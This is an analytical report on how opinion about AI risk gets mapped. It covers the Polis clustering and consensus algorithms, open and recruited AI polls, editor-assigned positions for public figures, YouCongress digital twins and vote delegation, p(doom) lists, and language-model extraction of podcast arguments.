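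A two-dimensional map can still leave out much of the variation in votes. In 2015 the Taiwanese civic project vTaiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. After moderation, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The first axis accounted for 22% of the variation in votes and the second for 6.2%, so the map left out almost 72%. Some of this was probably individual quirks that a map doesn't need to show. But two people who appeared side by side could have disagreed about many statements. Polis also forms its groups from the two-dimensional map, so it can't detect a division that the two axes don't capture.

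The axes depend on what participants choose to write about. Ten near-identical statements about when advanced AI will arrive would add ten columns of closely correlated votes. Timing could then dominate the map even if participants cared more about regulation. Small and colleagues report that effectively duplicate statements become more common as conversations grow.

### At least two groups

Polis finds its groups with a method called k-means. For a chosen number of groups, K, the software places K centre points on the map and assigns each participant to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its members, reassigns everyone, and repeats until the groups stop changing. To save computing time, Polis first gathers participants into up to 100 small clusters and then groups the clusters.

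The software tries values of K from 2 to 5 and compares the results by their silhouette coefficients. For each point, a is the average distance to the other members of its group, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The coefficient is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. If a = 1 and b = 4, it is 0.75, which indicates clear separation. For a point midway between two groups, it is about zero. Polis picks the K with the best overall score, but the display changes only after a new K has scored best four times in a row.

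Polis never tests a single-group solution (K = 1), so it would normally split participants into at least two groups even if they agreed about almost everything. Of the 114 conversations in Gelauff's collection with a recorded number of groups, 85 had two, 20 had three, six had four and three had five. A report that Polis "found two groups" is therefore weak evidence of a divided community, apart from the separate question of whether such groups are real camps.

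The number of groups also depends on the conversation's history, because each update starts from the previous axes and centre points. Gelauff recomputed the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations, without using this history. The number changed in 42 conversations and rose in 33 of those. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are more correct. The published data lack the intermediate steps, and Gelauff couldn't reproduce which participants belonged to which group.

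Grossi adds that k-means can put people in a group whose centre is far from their own position. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, concedes much of this. Its *Opinion Groups* says that there is no single right way to find groups, and that k-means is old and very limited in the patterns it can detect, but predictable and easy to interpret. Those two strengths are good reasons to use it for a live display that updates as votes arrive. They matter less once voting has closed, when organisers have time to compare several methods, as Gelauff recommends.

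### Which statement comes next

Participants don't choose which statements they see. Polis draws each one at random, giving some a better chance than others according to a priority score:

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

N is the number of votes the statement has received. The share who agree is a = (agrees + 1) / (N + 2), and the share who pass is p = (passes + 1) / (N + 2). E measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map. The last term gives new statements more weight. It falls from 9 with no votes to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten.

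The formula favours statements that people agree with. Suppose two statements have ten votes each and the same value of E. If everyone agreed with the first and disagreed with the second, their values of a are 11/12 and 1/12. The formula squares the ratio between them, so the first statement is 121 times as likely to appear next. After 30 votes each, it would be 961 times as likely. If someone posts "AI will never threaten humanity" on a forum where most early visitors are worried about AI, ten quick disagreements could mean that the statement is rarely shown to sceptics who arrive later and would support it.

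Small and colleagues call the routing "somewhat ad hoc". They explain that rewarding agreement helps to build consensus and that the bonus gives new statements a chance to be noticed. Gelauff found, however, that Polis gave every statement an equal chance of being shown until January 2018, and did so again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. Results from those periods aren't directly comparable with others. Researchers might be able to use conversations from the bug period to measure how much the usual routing inflates agreement.

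### Group-informed consensus

Ranking statements by overall agreement can leave out the views of a large minority. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) gives the example of a conversation in which 51% of participants support one set of statements and 49% support another. A list of the most popular statements would contain only those from the first set.

Polis addresses this with a score called group-informed consensus. For each group, the software calculates

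(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

and multiplies the results for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate at one half when a group hasn't voted, and stop a few early votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement.

Suppose 100 people in group A and 20 in group B vote on two statements. For statement X, 90 people in group A and 10 in group B agree, so the score is

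91/102 × 11/22 = 0.45

For statement Y, 70 people in group A and 15 in group B agree, which gives

71/102 × 16/22 = 0.51

| Statement | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Overall agreement | Score with two groups | Score if the groups merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 of 100 | 10 of 20 | 83% | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Y | 70 of 100 | 15 of 20 | 71% | 0.51 | 0.70 |

X is more popular overall, but Y has the higher score because most people in both groups support it. If the software merged the groups, X would score higher, even though no votes had changed. Which statement counts as the "consensus" therefore depends on how the software groups people.

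*Group Informed Consensus*, from Polis's developers at the Computational Democracy Project, warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. It also says that the power the score gives a small group is intentional. If all 100 people in group A agreed with a statement and all 20 in group B disagreed, its score would be only 0.045. This protects minorities, but it also lets a few determined opponents keep a statement off the consensus list if the software puts them in their own group.

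Scores from different conversations aren't comparable either. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 if there are two groups but only about 0.33 if there are five, because each extra group multiplies the score by another fraction. A group that hasn't seen a statement contributes one half, the same as a group that split evenly, so readers can't tell these cases apart from the score alone.

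Polis also looks for statements that set each group apart. It divides the estimated probability that a member of the group agrees by the probability that someone outside it does. For statement X, this ratio is 0.89 / 0.5, so people in group A are about 1.8 times as likely to agree as people in group B. The software then adjusts for how likely it is that the difference arose by chance. If it can't find a statement that a group is especially likely to support, it looks for one the group is especially likely to reject.

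### Two open polls about AI

In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation that works on public participation in technology, opened a Polis conversation called "Mapping the AI Hyperspace". It followed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. The organisers wanted to find out where people agreed and disagreed, then use the results to plan a series of public consultations called Alignment Assemblies. Anyone could take part, and the organisers said the map was not intended to be, and could not be, fully representative.

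The organisers promised to release a report and the data when the conversation closed. But the map is not among the pilots listed on the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* page, which links to results from its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Creative Commons. Without a final report, the map isn't evidence of what people thought about AI, only of what its organisers hoped to learn.

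A smaller poll on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a major topic, is more clearly documented. The post *LessWrong Poll on AGI* invited readers to vote on statements about AGI and existential risk. Within a month, 74 people had cast 2,095 votes on 55 statements, according to *Poll Results on AGI*. Polis placed 70 of the voters in two groups.

In the early results, the groups disagreed mainly about whether AGI had a more than 50% chance of arriving before 2040. Those who said yes also supported safety testing of new models in secure sandboxes as a near-term priority, while those who said no tended to agree that the chance of an AI takeover was below 15%. In this community, at least, people who expected AGI sooner seemed more concerned.

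The groups were unstable, however. One commenter saw them split into five for a while and then merge back into two, and another noticed that groups A and B had swapped labels. With so few participants, a few votes can move the axes or change the best value of K. Someone who looked only while there were five groups could have wrongly concluded that LessWrong had five schools of thought on AGI.

The answers to single statements are easier to interpret, because they don't depend on the grouping. *Poll Results on AGI* reports that 75% agreed that corporate or academic labs were likely to build AGI before any state did, and 18% passed. On technical research, 64% wanted a bigger focus and 30% passed. Early on, most people rejected the statement that AGI was more likely than not to arrive before 2030. The poll shows what a few dozen forum readers thought several years ago, and one of its statements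 uses PaLM, a Google model from 2022, as a yardstick for computing needs.

Both polls attracted people who already cared enough about AI to follow a link. Grace and colleagues could compare people who answered the AI Impacts survey with those who ignored the invitation, but an open Polis link has no list of invited people, so nobody can make that comparison or calculate a response rate. By default, Polis also recognises participants by a browser cookie, so one person with two devices may count as two participants.

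### Anthropic's recruited sample

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project took more care over who participated when they used Polis to gather rules for a chatbot. They invited about 1,000 US adults, chosen to be roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, to write and vote on principles for the chatbot to follow (Anthropic, 2023). Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. Polis identified two groups, but most statements had broad support. Anthropic turned the results into a list of 75 principles and trained a model on it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) presents the project as a response to growing agreement that developers should not be the only ones to decide how language models behave.

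A market research company recruited the participants, and the organisers screened out people with no prior knowledge of AI to avoid off-topic statements, so the sample wasn't a pure cross-section of the public. Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley* accepts that the screening was practical but questions how representative the final group was. People who have never read about AI may well have different opinions from people who have. Still, because the company recruited the participants, they hadn't simply found the poll through an interest in AI risk.

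Recruitment doesn't solve the problem of missing votes. On LessWrong, participants cast about half of the possible votes. In the Anthropic project, 1,000 people cast about 3% of the more than one million votes possible on 1,127 statements, or about 34 each. If Polis had picked the statements at random, two participants with 34 votes each would have had only about one statement in common, compared with about 15 on LessWrong. The true overlap was probably higher, because Polis shows some statements more often and moderators could reject others. But the software must have grouped many people who had voted on few of the same statements.

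This weakness is manageable in a poll meant to produce principles, because the organisers could look at the votes on each statement and ignore the groups. It would be much more serious in a poll meant to show how many camps people fall into.

*Recursive Public*, a project by Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, also used Polis to identify about a thousand people's priorities for governing AI. OpenAI funded the project, which tested language models as a way to map areas of agreement.

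### Hiding the results until people vote

A Polis organiser can let participants see the map while they are still voting. The developers hoped that seeing common ground would help people break deadlocks, but they acknowledged that the map might influence votes. In 2021 they knew of no study that had measured this effect. Organisers worried about it can turn the map off.

On the discussion website Society Speaks, participants in *How should policymakers address the societal impacts of AI developments in 2025* must vote on five statements before they can see the opinion groups or areas of consensus. According to the site, this prevents groupthink. The first round of a Delphi study has similar protection. However, Society Speaks participants can keep voting after they see the analysis, so only their first five votes are certain to be free of its influence.

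Hiding results does not affect which statements people see. On March 27, 2026, a single account posted all five opening statements for Society Speaks' *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026). Three argued that voluntary measures were not enough or called for stronger intervention. One supported incentives for companies to disclose risks, and one called for balancing innovation with safeguards. Sceptics could vote against these statements or add their own, but none of the five suggested that fears of catastrophe were exaggerated or that new rules might do more harm than good.

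Society Speaks promises an analysis once a discussion has at least seven participants, 20 votes and three votes on each statement. It uses the clustering method behind Polis, whose developers say the method needs dozens of people and tens of statements, so groups formed from seven people would mean very little. The counter for this discussion showed no participants and no votes, so it hadn't reached even the site's own threshold.

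### Who writes the statements, and who removes them

In the conversations Gelauff studied, organisers prepared a median of 23 seed statements. These made up about 18% of statements in the median conversation, so participants wrote most of them. Seeds still have an advantage because everyone who arrives early sees them. Small and colleagues point out that early participants miss statements added later unless they come back, and only 8.5% of participants in Gelauff's data returned for a second session.

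Organisers also decide which new statements other participants may see. About half of the conversations with a known policy used strict moderation, in which a statement stays hidden until a moderator approves it. Polis doesn't tell authors what happened to their statements. In conversations that stayed open to new statements, moderators rejected about 45% of participants' statements overall, and the median rejection rate per conversation was 30%.

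Gelauff found little sign that moderators used this power to remove opinions they disliked. Statements that moderators later rejected had drawn more passes than similar statements in the same conversations, but not significantly more disagreement. This suggests that moderators mostly removed statements that were unclear or off-topic. However, the comparison only covers statements that had at least ten votes before removal, so it can't show what moderators blocked at the start.

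In AI polls, it can be hard to tell an off-topic statement from an unwelcome one. *Alignment Assemblies* (2023), the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its first nine months, describes the editing rules for a consultation with OpenAI. Staff could reword or delete nonsense, abuse, irrelevant remarks and statements that nobody could act on. Its example of the last kind was "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL."

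That rule is sensible for a consultation meant to help a company decide which risks to measure. In a map of opinion about existential risk, it would remove one of the main positions in the debate, and readers could not tell that anyone had held it.

### Why there is so much agreement

Polis conversations usually produce a lot of agreement. In Gelauff's data, 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. The Collective Intelligence Project reports only a few divisive statements for every few hundred consensus statements in its processes, and concludes that the public is much less divided about AI than policymakers seem to be.

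The figures don't establish that the public is less divided, though it may be. People usually write statements that they support and expect others to support, and Polis then shows the popular ones more often. Agreeing is also easy when a statement comes with no alternative, as in the AI Policy Institute's survey. A statement such as "AI should be developed responsibly" could win support both from people who want to halt AI research and from people who want to speed it up.

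The Uber conversation shows that wording can create agreement and that agreement can still be useful. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but they accepted that the taxi service could improve. Nearly everyone agreed that safety was a top priority, which is too vague to settle anything. But participants on both sides also agreed that Uber drivers should have liability insurance covering their passengers, which is specific enough to write into a law. vTaiwan follows the online vote with face-to-face discussion, where people can work out what a popular statement would mean in practice.

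Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association near Amsterdam, told Connor that his group had stopped using Polis after one trial. The software had reported consensus, but he saw "no substantive connections between the statements" and thought people could reach consensus only by talking in person. His complaint is partly about the word "consensus", because Polis measures whether people separately accept the same statements without checking whether they do so for the same reasons or would agree on a plan that combines them.

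Language models could make the problem worse. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), the developers explored using them to help run conversations. Connor describes one experiment in which Anthropic's Claude summarised a discussion in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and then wrote new statements likely to win consensus. Connor argues that this produces "illusions of consensus", generic sentences that are widely acceptable but have little connection to what people were arguing about. The developers insist that models should not replace participants, and they imagined people voting on the new statements like any others. But a vote would not catch statements that people accept because the wording is so generic.

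Polis also records whether people agree but not how much they care. Someone who considers extinction the most important issue in the world and someone who has barely thought about it can cast identical votes. In 2021 the developers planned to let participants mark statements as important to them, which would help distinguish strong support from a lack of objections.

### Alternatives to the standard map

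Some newer tools keep the voting but change the analysis. According to Gelauff, by August 2026 Agora and Finland's Voxit had replaced Polis's own code for finding groups with a separate program called Red Dwarf. Agora also lets participants choose which statements to vote on. This avoids burying unpopular statements, but people may skip subjects that don't interest them, so which votes are missing could depend more on their interests.

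Organisers can also define groups without an algorithm. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* suggests using responses to a few hand-picked statements. For example, an AI poll could compare people who think the chance of an AI takeover is below 15% with those who don't. Readers would then know exactly what separates the groups, although the organiser would have chosen the dividing line.

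Grossi describes methods that don't use groups and instead select a short list of statements that represents as many participants as possible. Suppose 51 people support only statements P and Q, 49 support only R and S, and there is room for two statements. Choosing the most popular statements would give P and Q, leaving 49 people with nothing they support. One alternative is to count how many people support at least one statement on the list, which gives P and R a score of 100 and P and Q a score of 51.

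A second rule gives each person one point for the first statement they support on the list, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. P and Q then score 51 × 1.5, or 76.5, and P and R again score 100. On longer lists, the two rules can pick different statements, because the first adds no points when a person supports a second statement, while the second is designed to give larger groups more of the list.

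These rules still require estimates of how people would have voted on statements they never saw. But they avoid both the flat map and the choice of K, so the consensus can't change just because two groups have merged. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, with a nationally representative sample, in which people felt better represented by a summary from this family of methods than by one from Polis.

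## Positions assigned from quotations and signatures

Polis participants cast their own votes, but well-known people rarely join online polls. Several projects instead use their interviews, testimony to parliaments and social media posts to assign them positions on a chart.

These projects can compare people who would never sit on the same panel, but whoever assigns the positions may misinterpret a quotation or signature, a source of error that surveys don't have. Survey respondents may misread a question or hide an opinion, but they choose their own answers.

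### Guessing who thinks what about SB 1047

According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Finding Consensus*, Nathan Young and Robert Gordon founded FindingConsensus.AI. The site appeared in 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated the most expensive AI models had the governor not vetoed it. Young's team, which included Katja Grace of AI Impacts, read statements by public figures and organisations and guessed how each would answer questions about the bill, such as whether it would reduce large risks from AI, hamstring the AI industry, cover many models, or effectively ban open-source AI.

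Young defends guessing people's positions in *a new process for mapping discussions*, on the grounds that people often make their opinions clear without ever answering a specific question in a sentence or two. For example, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had made clear that it thought SB 1047 would damage the technology industry and perhaps drive companies out of San Francisco. Young considers it reasonable to show the firm as saying that the bill would almost certainly hamstring the industry, even without a perfect quotation. This is a fair reading of the firm's public stance, though it doesn't show whether its partners privately believed the claim. Leaving the firm out would hide a prominent opponent of the bill.

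Young decided not to go further and guess the opinions of organisations that had given no quotable view, because readers wouldn't expect entirely guessed positions and he wanted them to regard the site as legitimate. He had been tempted to do it because organisations benefit from staying vague about specifics, and an estimate on a public chart would take away some of that advantage.

He admits that some estimates may be wrong, so he lets people contact him to correct what the site shows about them and tries to make clear that the positions are estimates. If a journalist repeats one without that warning, he considers it the journalist's error. Corrections fix only the mistakes that somebody notices, and a person who never writes in may agree with the estimate or may never have heard of the site.

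Young found legitimacy "thorny" because people were wary of him making too many editorial decisions about what a public figure thinks. But several figures were happy to post quotes on Twitter specifically for the site. Those quotes are closer to survey answers because the speakers knew which question they were answering.

The site is much more useful for finding the reasons behind a disagreement than for measuring its size. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, expected the bill to cover models from more than ten companies in 2029, partly because nobody knew how its threshold for training costs would work in practice. Others were confident that it would cover fewer. A reader who sees this disagreement knows to look into how regulators would count training costs. One commenter had changed their mind about nuclear power because of surveys of scientists, but considered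 the site's sample far smaller and less representative than the samples in those surveys. They added that a newcomer worried about AI safety might conclude that the bill was good simply because AI safety people supported it.

### Twenty-two answers about extinction

A similar board of AI opinions begins with the question "What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?" Each entry has a quotation, a position on a scale from "Very unlikely" to "Almost certain", and a label showing how the editors chose the position. "Clearly Stated" should mean that the person answered the question, "Related Statement" that they said something close to an answer, and "Editors Estimate" that the editors guessed.

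| Position | Clearly Stated | Related Statement | Editors Estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Little chance | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Unlikely | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Probably not | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| About even | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Almost certain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 14 | 22 |

The editors guessed 14 of the 22 positions, or 64%. These include 13 of the 18 entries in the three lowest positions, which give the impression that most prominent people consider extinction improbable. Without the guesses, the "Very unlikely" group shrinks from eight entries to two: the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the AI Impacts survey, which gets one icon, like an individual person.

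Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is one of the eight. His entry quotes the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement implies neither that extinction is very unlikely nor that it is likely.

Other people on the board signed the same sentence. Geoffrey Hinton and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano are at "Little chance", Yoshua Bengio is at "Unlikely" and Jan Leike is at "About even". Since people at all of these positions signed it, Altman's signature isn't enough to place him at any one of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes another of his remarks, that superintelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He ranks AI above other threats there, but again gives no probability. The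 editors may have relied on a general impression of Altman's optimism, but readers can't check this. Leaving his position blank would have been more accurate.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, is also at "Very unlikely". Her quotation comes from a speech in which she told the European Parliament not to underestimate the "very real threats" from AI and then read out the same statement.

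Even the four "Clearly Stated" entries, which should be the most reliable, have problems. Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, and the editors put him at "Little chance". They put Lina Khan one step higher, at "Unlikely", for 15%, the midpoint of his range. Dario Amodei is also at "Unlikely" for 10–25%, but his estimate was for something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation", a broader event than extinction. The survey entry combines two questions. Its count of 1,321 researchers comes from the general question about extinction or disempowerment, but its wording "extremely bad" comes from the question about five possible outcomes. Both medians were 5%, so the mistake doesn't affect the position.

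Reducing an answer to one point on a scale can also make uncertainty look like a moderate opinion. Leike accepted an interviewer's range of 10% to 90%, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom said "Bigger than 5% and lower than 95%". Both men appear at "About even", next to each other in the middle of the chart. Someone who had studied the question and settled on 50% would appear there too. The editors also dropped a condition from Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer. He said that everyone would die if people actually tried to build artificial general intelligence, and they recorded this as "Almost certain" extinction. Someone who agreed with him but expected governments to ban the technology could give a much lower probability.

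Some of the editors' guesses fit figures that the same people gave elsewhere. Bengio's quotation contains no estimate, but *If Anyone Builds It* reports that he put the chance of catastrophe at around 20% in 2023, which matches "Unlikely", judging by Khan's and Amodei's entries. Hinton's "Little chance" was also reasonable when he estimated the chance at 10%, but his quotation is from May 2023, and a year later he said more than 50%. None of the extinction entries contains a quotation from after May 2024, so the chart shows, at best, what people thought at that time.

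There are two more kinds of error in the board's other questions. Its scale measures likelihood, but the editors also use it for policy preferences, so LeCun's answer to how much governments should regulate advanced AI is "Very unlikely". On whether open-sourcing advanced models would be good for humanity, the editors attribute nearly the same sentence about the benefits and security risks of publishing model weights to both Amodei's US Senate testimony in July 2023 and a US executive order in October 2023. The wording comes from the order, so the attribution to Amodei is probably a mistake. Despite the similar wording, the editors put Amodei at "Unlikely" and the US government at least two steps higher, at "About even".

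### From digital twins to sourced quotes

A commenter on *a new process for mapping discussions* suggested using a language model to sort public figures' statements by issue and estimate each figure's stance, with a person approving each entry before publication. YouCongress, an open-source polling site founded by Hector Perez Arenas, initially tried a much bolder approach.

When a user created a poll, the site used AI to generate opinions and votes for "digital twins" of notable people before anyone had voted. Perez Arenas expected the twins to be most accurate on subjects where a person's views were consistent and well documented, such as Greta Thunberg's on climate change, but gave no measurements of their accuracy. Users could replace a twin's answer with a real quotation if they cited a source. The people represented could log in through Twitter to edit or delete their entries, or turn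 off their twins.

A digital twin's position is harder to check than one of Young's guesses. A reader of FindingConsensus.AI can compare a position with the quotation beside it and decide that the editor read too much into it. The model wrote both the twin's vote and the words that appeared to support it. A fluent paragraph in Bill Gates's name could have convinced readers that Gates had a position on a question he had never considered.

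YouCongress removed the twins in September 2025 and now uses sourced quotes to determine the positions of experts and public figures. For each new topic, AI searches for quotations and people verify them. This should prevent invented opinions if the checker opens the source and reads the text around the quotation. It can't prevent disagreement about what a real sentence implies. The Altman entry, for example, would pass a source check because he did sign the statement.

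In February 2026 the site restored logins through X (formerly Twitter) after suspending them for several months. Quoted people can again log in to change or delete their entries, which is quicker than writing to an editor. But deletions can also distort the record. A politician could remove an accurate quotation because it had become embarrassing, and readers would see only that the politician had no entry.

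### How one misread quote can change many votes

YouCongress also lets users delegate their votes, including to public figures whose positions come from quotations. A user picks a list of delegates, and unless the user votes personally on a poll, the site counts their vote with the majority of the delegates who have taken a position on it.

Suppose that 100 users pick the same five delegates, whom the site records as three for and two against a ban on superintelligence. All 100 delegated votes follow the majority and count for the ban. Another 300 people vote for themselves, 140 for the ban and 160 against, so the result is 240 to 160, or 60% in favour. If someone misread a quotation and one of the three recorded supporters actually opposes the ban, the delegates' majority is against it, and so all 100 delegated votes should be too. The correct result is then 140 to 260, or 35% in favour,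 which means the misreading added 25 percentage points and reversed the outcome.

How often this happens depends on how divided the delegates are. In a hypothetical case, each delegate has an independent 10% chance of being placed on the wrong side because of a misread quotation.

| True split among five delegates | Chance that the recorded majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0.9% |
| 4 to 1 | 5% |
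| 3 to 2 | 22% |

The majority rule corrects errors when delegates mostly agree, but it more than doubles the original 10% error rate when they are closely divided. Delegates are likely to be closely divided on the contested questions for which people most want to know what experts think.

In a normal poll, mistakes partly cancel out because a few people click the wrong option in each direction. Delegation removes this protection, because everyone who relies on a misread delegate gets the same error. Perez Arenas has also considered letting votes pass through delegates of delegates, which would spread errors further and, he has acknowledged, could make users' intentions less clear.

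Votes on YouCongress have been private by default since August 2025, which gives people more freedom to vote honestly. But users can delegate only to people whose votes are public, which limits delegates to public figures and users willing to publish their opinions. The site could reduce the damage from errors in attributed positions by showing how many votes came through each delegate and flagging any poll in which changing one attributed position would reverse the result.

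### Letting people place themselves

Another solution is to ask people to fill in their own positions. In 2023 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published AI Views Snapshots, a one-page image with a dozen statements about advanced AI and a probability scale for each. Bensinger thought that arguments on Twitter had become too concerned with which tribe people belonged to, and wanted people to post specific probabilities instead. The topics include whether AI will outperform the best human scientists by 2035, whether AI will disempower humanity within ten years of reaching that level, and whether governments will handle the risk reasonably. People could mark their own estimates and any other answers they thought a reasonable, informed person might give.

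Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, was one of the people who did so. Tang was nearly certain that AI better than the best human scientists would exist by 2035, but gave only about a 1% chance that it would exist by 2100. When a reader pointed out the apparent contradiction, Tang explained that human scientists would also improve a great deal, so AI might be ahead in 2035 and behind by the end of the century. An editor working from speeches would probably never have guessed this pair of estimates, and might have changed it, thinking it was a typing error.

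People who place themselves on a chart can still interpret its wording differently. Readers of the Snapshots disagreed about whether a friendly AI that took over the world would count as "disempowering" humanity. One participant considered humanity to be in power as long as most governments could still collect taxes and spend them on things like roads and hospitals. The sample also consisted of people who follow debates about AI risk closely enough to fill in such a chart, and few of the people on the AI opinions board are likely to do that.

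Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, wrote Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* after someone misinterpreted his beliefs. The essay shows how much a single figure leaves out. Alexander's p(doom) is 20%, which is his estimate that the first AIs humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate humanity, he sees a further 30% chance that human potential will be permanently curtailed in some other way, for example by a dictatorship. If the 30% applies to the remaining 80% of cases, the combined risk is

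20% + 0.8 × 30% = 44%

Existential risk usually includes permanent losses of this kind, so an editor could justify listing Alexander at either 20% or 44%, depending on the definition.

Alexander also explains why he hasn't changed his 20% estimate, although he now sees a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to pause AI development. If a pause eliminated the risk, his estimate would fall to 12%. But he thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger, and that it is more likely in worlds that were safer anyway. His actual estimate is a few points below 20%, and he rounds it up because people get annoyed by overly specific numbers like 18%. He admits he may also be attached to a number that "doesn't sound too high or too low". So even a figure from someone's own essay can partly reflect how they expect readers to react.

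Projects that guess people's positions could use self-placements to measure their accuracy. They could ask editors or a language model to place Alexander, Tang and others who have placed themselves, using earlier statements and without seeing their answers, and then compare the guesses with those answers. The error rate would be most informative about people who write a lot about AI, and probably too low for politicians who have rarely mentioned it.

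### Lists of p(doom) figures

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, ranks individual estimates and survey averages together in its *List of p(doom) values*. It links each percentage to its source and warns that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon. The ranking also includes comparisons such as a gunshot wound to the chest, BASE jumping every week for a year, and ten rounds of Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers and a spin before each shot, ten rounds carry an 84% chance of death. These comparisons make the stakes vivid, but they mix odds that anyone can calculate with personal guesses.

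Paul Christiano's estimates show how figures can mislead when they are quoted without their definitions. Besides the 10–20% chance of a deadly takeover, he gave two other estimates in 2023, which *If Anyone Builds It* quotes in full. Both cover the ten years after building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He put the chance that most humans will die in that period at 20%, and the chance that humanity will have "irreversibly messed up our future" at 46%. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which cites Wikipedia and PauseAI among its sources, lists only the 46%, just after survey results on extinction. A reader would reasonably conclude that Christiano thinks extinction is almost as likely as not, when his estimate for most people dying was less than half as high.

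Improve the News' *ai existential threat* similarly reports Amodei's range as a 10–25% chance of AI "destroying humanity", although he was talking about something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation. ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders* quotes him with dates, so readers can see that he said 10–25% in October 2023 and 25% in September 2025. Dates matter because some people revise their estimates drastically. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his figure was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier.

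Experts can also misstate each other's positions. *If Anyone Builds It* corrects a claim by Hinton that Yudkowsky is 99.999% confident of disaster, and calls that "an insane degree of confidence". *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Yudkowsky above 95%. A 95% chance of disaster leaves a one-in-20 chance that things will turn out well, compared with one in 100,000 at 99.999%, though the two figures look close on a chart.

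Some lists add an editor's interpretation to each person's numerical estimate. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* groups people by whether they seem to think outside controls on AI are sufficient.

Globaia's *How It Could Go* is more careful. Its editors plot only figures that people stated, and have removed those they couldn't trace to the person's own words. Differently shaped markers separate four questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether humans will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. People who have never given a number appear with their words in a separate band, and Altman's signature would belong there. Dashed arrows mark revised estimates.

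Globaia also converts some forecasts into yearly risks, to compare them with safety limits for other technologies. If P is the chance of disaster by 2100 and p is the chance in each of 75 years, then

1 − P = (1 − p)^75

The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction by 2100, or about 1 in 2,500 a year if the risk is the same every year. That is four times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that Globaia gives for an existing dam. But the experts didn't expect a constant risk. Their median for extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, or roughly 1 in 40,000 a year, so they expected nearly all of the risk to come after 2030. Estimates without a deadline, which include many of the figures people quote, can't be converted to a yearly risk this way.

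Even an accurate list would cover only people willing to state a number. Someone who built a search tool for 392 podcast episodes, many from shows about AI safety, reported that p(doom) estimates ranged from 10% to 99%. Commenters objected that people who appear on such shows and use the term tend to have higher estimates, and the tool's creator agreed. LeCun and others who reject the idea of p(doom) rarely appear on these shows, and when they do, they usually dispute the premise instead of giving a low figure.

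People with the same p(doom) can also disagree about what to do. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that one person may have a high p(doom) because they think humanity can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think humanity could but won't. The first might see little point in a treaty, while the second might campaign for one.

### Language models as readers

Language models can process thousands of pages, far more than the few dozen quotations an editor can read. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several models to analyse interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. The models identified each conclusion a speaker reached about AI, the premises behind it, and how the premises fitted together. They classified every premise as a current fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value, then compared the arguments of optimists and pessimists.

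On existential risk, the models identified 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. They classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs of opposing conclusions from different speakers as ones that no single person could hold together. The share was 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships. The disagreements about existential risk came mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, which fits what the Forecasting Research Institute found when it brought skeptics and concerned participants together for eight weeks. Because these numbers count conclusions and pairs rather than people, guests who talked about AI at length influenced them more than guests who mentioned it briefly.

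The models filled in at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated for 76% of the conclusions. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that permanently safe AI would require software with no bugs for a hundred years or more, and the models added that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Yampolskiy would probably accept this premise, since his argument needs it. Filling in value premises is riskier, because people with different values can support the same conclusion. Speakers left 43% of the value premises unstated, compared with 9% of the factual ones.

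Koçak and colleagues had two people check the extracted arguments for thirty speakers. They stress that they analysed what guests said, which may differ from the guests' private reasons for their opinions.

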